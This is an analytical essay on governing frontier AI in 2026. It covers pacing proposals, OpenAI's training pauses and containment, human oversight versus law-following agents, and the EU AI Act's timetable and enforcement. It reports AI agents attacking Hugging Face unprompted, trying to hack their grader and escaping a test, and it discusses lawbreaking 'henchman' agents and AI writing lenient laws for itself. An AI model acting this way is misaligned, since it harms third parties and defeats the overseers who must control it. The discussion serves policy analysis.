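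The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to adopt stronger rules, while the FRONTIER Act would bar them from adding their own requirements on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a single set of rules, but state legislatures, which have so far acted first, could no longer do so in those areas. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded the bill as still in committee in September. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins on 3 January.

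### Who would control the faster rules

Rules made quickly tend to rely on experts, many of whom work for AI companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This might be a sign of regulatory capture, but legislators may also have preferred measures they knew companies could carry out.

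In a letter to Senate leaders that September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards written by the government and for mandatory independent audits. But the government often lacks the knowledge to write such standards. Kelly's resident examiners would supply some of it, though they might also grow sympathetic to the people they worked beside, an old complaint about bank supervisors.

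Another objection is that elected legislators lose control when agencies can rewrite the rules. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the President to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. The President may therefore end up controlling a flexible power given to an expert agency, and a court may read that power narrowly. She proposes putting specific duties in the statute and letting citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce them. That seems sensible for duties that will stay relevant, such as reporting incidents. Detailed technical duties would go out of date, which is the problem flexible rules were meant to solve.

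The FRONTIER Act protects developers from hasty orders in a more conventional way. A developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections are probably worth having, but each takes some time.

### The case for slowing AI down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is the best-known recent case for slowing down, and its author heads a company that would have to do so. It gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, which Amodei thinks could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their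 work.

The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has unusual access to the technology, but this is still a forecast, and the incident is better evidence of how such agents behave than of how soon they could do that much harm.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

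- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

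Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He rejected earlier calls for a pause because, he argues, models in 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now, so nobody would have known what to do with the time. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. His proposal to slow down once evidence has started to arrive is a reasonable answer to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. It does not resolve the second half, that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it, because firms have already built much of their work around AI.

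Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. The European Commission was less enthusiastic, and a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and since August the EU's AI Office has been able to have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Legal experts disagree about how far those powers apply to a model in testing.

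The Commission's answer also seems too confident because officials cannot respond promptly to incidents that companies do not report. After OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository, the company failed to file a report that the AI Act required. Restricting one dangerous model is also different from setting a pace for the whole industry. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, seemed to accept this when she said, in the same week as the spokesperson's remark, that she would bring the leading developers together to discuss pacing.

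*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within twelve months. He cannot enforce that deadline, and a framework agreed that quickly may have to leave the hardest questions about verification for later.

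### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

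OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

This is decent evidence that a large developer can stop its most valuable work, fix a known problem and start again, but much weaker evidence for the kind of slowdown Amodei wants. The September pause lasted eleven days, while he hopes to gain a year or two. OpenAI decided what to stop and when to resume, and none of its competitors had to stop with it. Containment is also a fairly well-defined engineering task, whereas nobody can say in advance how long it will take to make a model trustworthy.

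### Competition, verification and lost benefits

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. Amodei's plan tries to avoid this by starting with a step that a company can take without slowing down, and by limiting progress only through agreements. But an agreement among competitors to develop their products more slowly looks much like a cartel, which is one reason he asks for government support.

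It also matters who proposes the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere, but a limit that kept competitors in their present order would still benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limit, though it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

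Competition between countries is harder to deal with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting incidents. But a hotline is far less than an agreement to limit the pace of development, and Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

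To enforce any speed limit, inspectors would also need something to measure. They could count computing power, but a developer can make progress with better methods instead of more chips. They could try to measure how much of the research AI does, but companies would dispute what counts. Evaluators inside a company can examine its training process directly instead of relying on its reports, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But unless a law guarantees their access, the company can ask them to leave. Outsiders are far less likely to see inside a Chinese laboratory or a secret military project.

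Amodei takes the objection from lost benefits personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a year's delay will lead to more deaths. Supporters of pacing can reply that the delay would affect only new capabilities, while hospitals are still learning to use the models they have. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and people who accept the same facts about the recent incidents disagree widely about that.

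Some critics think Amodei underrates the danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a legal speed limit to prevent the fullest form of recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. A legislature would have to pass that limit, and someone would have to update its definition as the methods changed.

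## The view that people must supervise, and the view that limits must be built into the system

Limiting the pace of AI research would not stop an agent that is already misbehaving in a shop. Regulators usually learn of an agent's mistakes later, from an incident report, a complaint or a lawsuit, so something else has to restrain it until then. Some people think a person with the authority to step in should do this, while others think the limits must be built into the system.

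### Why a person should be in charge

Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October, argued that people must never delegate certain decisions to machines, such as putting someone on a target list or in a border-control database. In the English text, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced in *Report from the Vatican* (2026), the Pope said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This standard is demanding, because an official who approves four hundred database entries an hour by clicking a button is supervising in some sense but can hardly be informed about any of them.

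Leo XIV also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". This argument holds even if people make no better decisions than machines, because someone wrongly placed on a list still needs a person who can explain the decision, reverse it and answer for it.

The law can hold a deployer responsible even when nobody was watching the agent, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. That is enough when money can repair the harm, but not when someone is killed by mistake. The argument from responsibility therefore seems strongest for irreparable harms. The Pope's list of life, freedom and force fits this fairly well, although it leaves some hard cases, such as an agent that screens housing applications.

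Another argument for supervision, about who has the right to decide, led to a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, if AI proves clearly better than people at work such as curing diseases and averting disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Its supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

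Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day the report came out. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he considered wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car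 or designing a cancer drug.

In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quoted Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

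Amodei's distinction is useful, but many public jobs fall on both sides of it. An agent that decides applications for disability benefits from start to finish both completes a task and governs the applicants. The argument from legitimacy also supports less supervision than it may seem to. Legitimacy requires that people choose what to delegate and can take it back, but it does not obviously require them to review each decision. A parliament could openly decide to let agents settle small tax refunds with no official reviewing them, and a later parliament could reverse that.

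Supervision also gives people a chance to correct mistakes that nobody planned for. The person who writes a limit has to imagine the situation in advance. The landlord whose agent switched off the pavement heating might have forbidden the agent to touch the fire alarms but never thought about ice. A caretaker who saw the ice could have turned the heating back on without a rule about it.

This may matter more for AI than for human staff. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that developers are likely to build many different agents on a handful of base models, so one flaw can spread to all of them. A person has different weaknesses from those agents.

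The comparison with self-driving cars raises a serious objection to the case for human supervision. If supervisors override a car's good decisions more often than its bad ones, supervision causes deaths. People who value supervision for the sake of responsibility or legitimacy can say that it is sometimes worth those deaths, but people who want it to catch mistakes cannot say this, because their case depends on how well supervisors perform, which is an empirical question. Supervision also depends on the supervisor's good intentions. A manager who wants to defraud customers will not stop the agent that is doing it.

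### Why the limit might have to be inside the system

The argument for built-in limits has three steps:

1. Agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review.
2. Penalties do not deter software as they deter people.
3. Something must therefore restrain the agent within each decision, before it acts.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that legislators did not write existing laws with the small decisions of billions of AI agents in mind. Nobody could approve each of those decisions. The number of decisions is a weaker argument against relying on people to stop a system, since one person can switch off a thousand agents if something alerts them in time.

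For the second step, Kolt starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to view it as a "bad man" would, caring only about material consequences. For an agent, the equivalent penalties might be cancelling its registration, confiscating its assets or deleting it. Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat would change the agent's behaviour.

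But the threat of damages can still influence the firms behind the agents, so the second step is most persuasive where the people responsible are hard to sue. Government is an important example, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

An agent that obeyed the law only to avoid penalties would look for loopholes. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find new tricks, some beyond human comprehension. Kolt would prefer agents to have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "internal point of view", which means using a rule to judge one's own conduct instead of merely predicting who will be punished. Kolt thinks this would be very hard to achieve in software, and hard even to measure.

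The third step leaves open whether the restraint should be a trained limit or a hard limit. A hard limit such as a spending cap also applies before every purchase. But a cap cannot be used to distinguish an honest advertisement from a fraudulent one, so proposals to make agents obey the law have mostly relied on training.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed law-following AI in a series of online posts in 2022. *Law-Following AI 1* defines it as a system designed to comply rigorously with a specified set of human rules. The system interprets the rules by legal methods, as though they applied to it as they would to a person. It is meant to obey them even if its principal (the person it acts for) does not want it to.

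O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, develop the idea for agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are equally loyal but will break the law for their principal's benefit when they are likely to get away with it. A competent henchman would still avoid many crimes, because a lawsuit would hurt its principal. Suppose a builder wants to win a contract and its agent finds a way to read a rival's confidential bid. A henchman would read the bid if the risk of detection were low enough, while a law-following agent would refuse even if the builder ordered it to.

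*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that there may be a market for AI henchmen, and focuses mainly on government. A ruler who wants to imprison opponents unlawfully needs the help of many officials, and some may refuse. Agents that would obey any order would remove this protection. The article therefore argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them any government power.

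Here the agent acts as a check on its supervisor. It can still remain under human control, because an agent can refuse an order and let people switch it off. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A conflict could still arise if the order to stop were unlawful, for example if an official shut down an agent that was preserving evidence for a court. It seems safer to let the official stop the agent and have the court deal with the unlawful order than to build agents that decide when people may switch them off.

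Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant law, keep track of amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

They would also change the law to impose duties directly on agents. An agent would then be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights, without needing to be a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds existing models for this in Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. Neither is a legal person, but both have their own assets and a claimant can sue them. An agent could similarly have a separate fund to pay fines and damages.

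This answers only part of the Pope's objection. Someone injured by an agent could still have to sue a faceless fund, and if the fund were too small to cover the damages, the developer might avoid paying the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep developers and users liable in addition to giving the agent its own duties, which seems essential.

Their proposal is more modest than its name suggests, because it does not demand perfect obedience to every law. They think the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law matter more than obscure regulations, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risks. They are unsure when requiring agents to follow the law is justified outside the highest-stakes settings. In those settings, a deployer would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it, while fines and damages might be enough elsewhere.

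### How a written document enters training

Developers can already train models on written principles. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI's published "Model Spec" describe how each company's models should behave.

In outline, the model first answers a large number of requests. People, or another AI model, judge those answers against the document. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to give the kind of answer that was rated well, and repeats the process many times. Some models also consult the written principles while they work out an answer. The deployer can add instructions in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives along with each user's request, and filters can block some requests and answers.

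This process gives the model a tendency to behave as the judges preferred, including in cases where they misread the document. It does not store the document in the model as a list of rules that an engineer could check. Testing is needed to establish whether models reliably keep to limits trained in this way.

Anthropic's original constitution, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's equivalent document ranks rules in a "chain of command" and requires models to comply with applicable laws. Kolt notes that Anthropic's revised constitution of January 2026 does not list breaking the law among its "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do. But Amodei has said that every model's constitution could in principle be required to begin with a "special section that takes precedence", and Kolt suggests that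 the law could be that section.

### A sales agent and a consumer-protection rule

Law-following AI is part of the wider project of legal alignment, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues divide into three pathways.

An online shop tells an agent to maximise sales of a mattress. The agent finds that a banner reading "Only 3 left!" increases sales by a fifth, although the warehouse holds 4,000. A consumer-protection law forbids traders from misleading customers about price or availability.

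The pathway of legal content treats the law itself as a limit on what the agent may do. The agent does not post the banner because it is false, even if the shop's owner insists, and this would be so whether or not the statute formally applied to software. The agent can still pursue the owner's goal honestly, for example by offering faster delivery.

The legal interpretation pathway concerns how an agent reads a rule when its application is unclear. Suppose the agent raises the price by a dollar after every three sales and posts a banner reading "Only 3 left at this price!" The banner is literally true, but a judge would probably look at the purpose of the rule and at how courts had treated similar tricks, and conclude that it misleads people. An agent trained in the same methods should reach the same conclusion, and could also apply them to vague instructions from a company. Kolt, Caputo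 and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells an agent to "respect privacy" when a user has asked it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts.

The legal-structure pathway borrows arrangements that the law uses to make people trustworthy when they act for others. Under agency law, the sales agent would stay within the authority the shop gave it and ask before doing something unusual, such as halving the price. Duties of loyalty would require it to avoid conflicts of interest, for instance if its provider earned a commission from the mattress manufacturer. If it gave the advertising work to another agent, it could not pass on more authority than it had.

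In this example, legal structure mostly protects the shop, because the shop is the principal. The customer depends on the content of consumer law, unless she has a shopping agent with a duty of loyalty to her. A developer who used only the structural pathway could build a sales agent that is perfectly loyal to the shop but deceives its customers.

### Which law, and who chooses it

If the shop is in Ireland, the agent runs on servers in Virginia and the customer lives in Brazil, the agent must first work out which country's law to follow. Courts have rules for resolving these conflicts, and the agent could use the delivery address to look up the relevant consumer law. The choice is harder when countries disagree about basic rights. One government may ban criticism that another protects, and an agent helping an exiled journalist may have connections to both countries. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues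 leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose which law the agent follows.

Many laws also depend on a person's state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and it is unclear how this applies to a machine. One response is to adapt legal concepts, for instance by defining "intent" for algorithms. Another is to design agents to avoid anything that would be illegal if a person did it. California's SB 53 similarly refers to models whose conduct would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

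The second approach is easier to build, but it does not fully avoid the problem, because whether a person committed fraud also depends on what that person knew. A developer can get around this by training the agent never to make a claim that its own records contradict, but a court that has to decide on a punishment afterwards cannot avoid the question this way.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about cases such as a tax law that harms a minority with too little political power to change it. One option is to rely on international human rights. But an agent that may reject unjust laws needs some way to identify them, and a clever user could try to persuade it that a just law was unjust. Rigid obedience also has drawbacks, since most people would want a self-driving car to break the speed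 limit in some medical emergencies.

Unjust laws are a particular problem for the argument about government. Law-following agents would get in the way of a ruler who ignored the constitution, but they would offer much less protection against one who had it lawfully amended first.

The main reason for using law is that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now choose the values in their documents, and the public has little say. In a democracy, elected legislatures make laws through a process that people can observe and influence. This is an advantage, but a developer following the law would still have to choose which laws to emphasise, how strictly to train on them and whose interpretation to use. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access to the specifications and system prompts that companies use, which would at least make these choices visible.

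Hernandez Delgado doubts that law can replace moral values as a target. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will exploit loopholes, as with the price banner. One that follows the spirit of the law must work out what each rule is for, which takes moral and social judgment, so the developer still has to choose values. This seems partly right, since deciding whether a banner is misleading requires some idea of fair dealing. But the wording of the statute and decades of decisions about advertising narrow the possible answers far more than an instruction to "be fair" would.

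### When AI helps to write the law

AI systems have begun to influence the rules that are supposed to restrain them. In 2023 a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do the same nationally. Anthropic's revised constitution credits several Claude models as contributors and says that in many cases they provided first drafts. Kolt worries that an agent that helped write cryptocurrency regulations could make them more lenient for itself or other agents that trade online. If that happened, the law would no longer be an independent limit on those agents.

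Kolt, Caputo and colleagues suggest restricting AI's role in lawmaking and keeping people able to make the important legal decisions. Built-in limits would then still depend on human supervision, but people would supervise legislation instead of each sale. This should be more manageable, because parliaments pass far fewer laws than agents make decisions, though legislators would still have to understand what they were voting on.

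An agent that obeyed the law could still cause harm. Much harmful conduct is legal, and actions that would be trivial if one person took them could cause serious harm if millions of agents did. For this reason, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and state that it is "not a substitute for legal regulation". A developer or user could still be liable for harm caused by an agent designed to comply with the law. However, Kolt and colleagues suggest that laws written for people might help with speed and scale, because having to follow them could slow agents down enough for people to monitor them and intervene. For instance, a law requiring a week's notice of a price increase would delay an agent as much as it delays a shopkeeper.

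Legal alignment is also subject to part of the pacing problem. When a legislature amends a statute, the agent's target changes without any company having to rewrite its principles. But the developer still has to retrain the model or give it a reliable way to find the new text, and the agent has no new law to follow on harms that legislators have not yet dealt with.

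## Do laws and technical standards arrive in time?

Even an agent trained to follow the law depends on how quickly lawmakers and standards bodies work. The EU AI Act is a good case for measuring that speed because its dates are public and much of it relies on technical standards that lawmakers left others to write.

### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

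| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

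A stand-alone high-risk system might be software that screens job applicants. One inside a product might be a safety component of a lift.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. Model providers had a year to prepare between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement. But lawmakers moved the high-risk dates at the last moment. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of high-risk rules would have applied. The Council's release, carried in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, sets out the new dates. National governments also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up their regulatory sandboxes.

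The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the dates on which the rules apply because technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. Lawmakers argued in the text that applying the rules on time would have raised firms' costs too much.

For some products, the delay will be longer than the table shows. If a firm has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. AI products change often, so many may lose this exemption quickly, but the exemption gives firms a reason not to change old systems.

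Other parts of the Act started on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, most chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The next day, the Commission reported in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

### How a technical standard is made

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for high-risk systems through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it asked for them, among them risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. In outline, the process has five steps:

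1. The Commission sends a request that names the legal requirements each standard should cover.
2. Experts who join through their national standards bodies write a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties can comment.
4. National members hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
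5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard legal force. After that, a regulator who suspects that a firm following the standard has broken the Act has to prove it.

The clearest example so far is EN 18286, the quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its controls, documentation and monitoring. The Commission made its request in May 2023. The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took about 41 months: roughly 29 for the draft to reach the public enquiry, about nine more to reach adoption, and another three for the Commission's check. Most of the time therefore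 went on getting experts to agree on a text, before anyone outside the committee could formally object.

This has several likely causes. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, points out that the request came well before Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act. Starting early was meant to save time, but the committee was working towards a law that was still changing, and the Commission later had to amend the request. Standards also depend on consensus, and JTC 21 had drawn unusually wide participation, from industry, small firms, universities and campaign groups. The committee could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI available from 2023, because the Commission decided that the standard's aims and definitions did not match the Act's.

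By October 2025 the standards bodies were worried enough about delays to change their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, they would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern was reasonable, since a firm can rely on the first version in court even if the comments on it were right. Skipping a vote also wouldn't speed up drafting, the slowest stage, but the new expert group does at least address that.

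A law can still apply when a technical standard is late. Providers could have chosen their own way to show that a system was, for example, accurate enough, but they would not have known whether a regulator would agree. Small firms would have found this especially hard. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards do not arrive, but these were not ready either.

The Commission at first wanted the new dates to depend on whether the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This seems wise, because firms have experts on the drafting committee and could have delayed their own duties by drafting slowly if the dates had depended on the standards.

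EN 18286 has been published, but it is one of a planned set of standards, and much work remains. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks, alongside work on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, although the same notice announces that "this standard changes everything". A provider that follows the standard has good evidence that its paperwork and procedures are in order, but still needs another way to show that the system itself is accurate or secure.

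American work on agent standards is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched an initiative on agents through CAISI, its AI testing centre. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST began by asking for comments on security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, because they might help shape the standards before these influenced government purchasing and bank supervision. That is probably good advice, but it also shows that the companies that take part early are likely to write the first drafts.

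### Who enforces the rules

A law can apply on time and still have too few people to enforce it. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, had 145 staff in July 2026. Counts of its technical unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. A Commission official said 38 people worked in AI safety and another 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

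Whichever figure is right, the unit is small for a job that includes testing several large companies' most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. A panel of 60 independent experts can help. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

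Meanwhile, the office's workload is growing. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also made the office responsible for more of the products built on general-purpose models, including those inside very large platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks the office to act against a system it supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

The AI Office was quick to use its new powers. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and that providers of models with systemic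 risk got extra questions. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order changes and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

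Three weeks is fast for any regulator, which suggests the staff had prepared the questions beforehand. Sending questions is also the easiest thing the office can do. Checking the answers against a model's behaviour takes far more skilled work, and a unit of about 36 people will be short of skilled staff to do it.

National authorities are further behind. Each member state had until August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce the Act, including a single point of contact. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in March that most EU countries had missed the deadline for setting up authorities to oversee high-risk systems. The day after enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement would depend on authorities with proper powers and enough money.

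### How far AI moves in the meantime

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months to take effect after it is drafted, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time.

The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in the paper's most recent data. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was just over four months.

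Suppose lawmakers draft a rule when the best agents can manage fifteen-minute tasks, and they assume that a person will review each finished task. The rule takes effect two years later. If the length of tasks that agents can manage doubles every seven months, it will have grown by a factor of about 11 (2^(24/7)), to nearly three hours. If it doubles every four months, it will have grown by a factor of 64 (2^(24/4)), to sixteen hours. On the faster estimate, a person who reviews only finished tasks would then see the agent's work once or twice a day instead of several times an hour.

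The result is very sensitive to the doubling time *d*, because *d* is in the exponent. If *d* were three months, the factor for two years would be 256. All of these figures are rough guides at best, because nobody knows *d* precisely and it could change over time.

The time horizon has other limits. The test tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to score, while much real work involves other people and unclear goals. The horizon is also based on succeeding half the time, which would be useless in many jobs. In the 2025 study, horizons at 80% reliability were several times shorter, though they grew at about the same rate. The measure doesn't cover how many people use a model or how much harm it can do, so a horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous.

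Most importantly, the formula does not measure how quickly a rule becomes outdated. A duty to report serious incidents, unlike a compute threshold, makes as much sense for sixteen-hour tasks as for fifteen-minute ones. The calculation is therefore a good reason to keep numbers and test methods out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to think every statute comes too late.

### Rules that came within months

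Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT four months after its release on 30 November 2022. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, objecting that the company had shown no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and had no way to keep out young children. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

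The authority could move so fast because it used emergency powers under a data protection law that had applied since 2018. This supports the view that existing law is often enough, at least for harms it already covers. The order dealt with personal data and children, and the authority could not have used it against, for example, a model that helps people break into computers.

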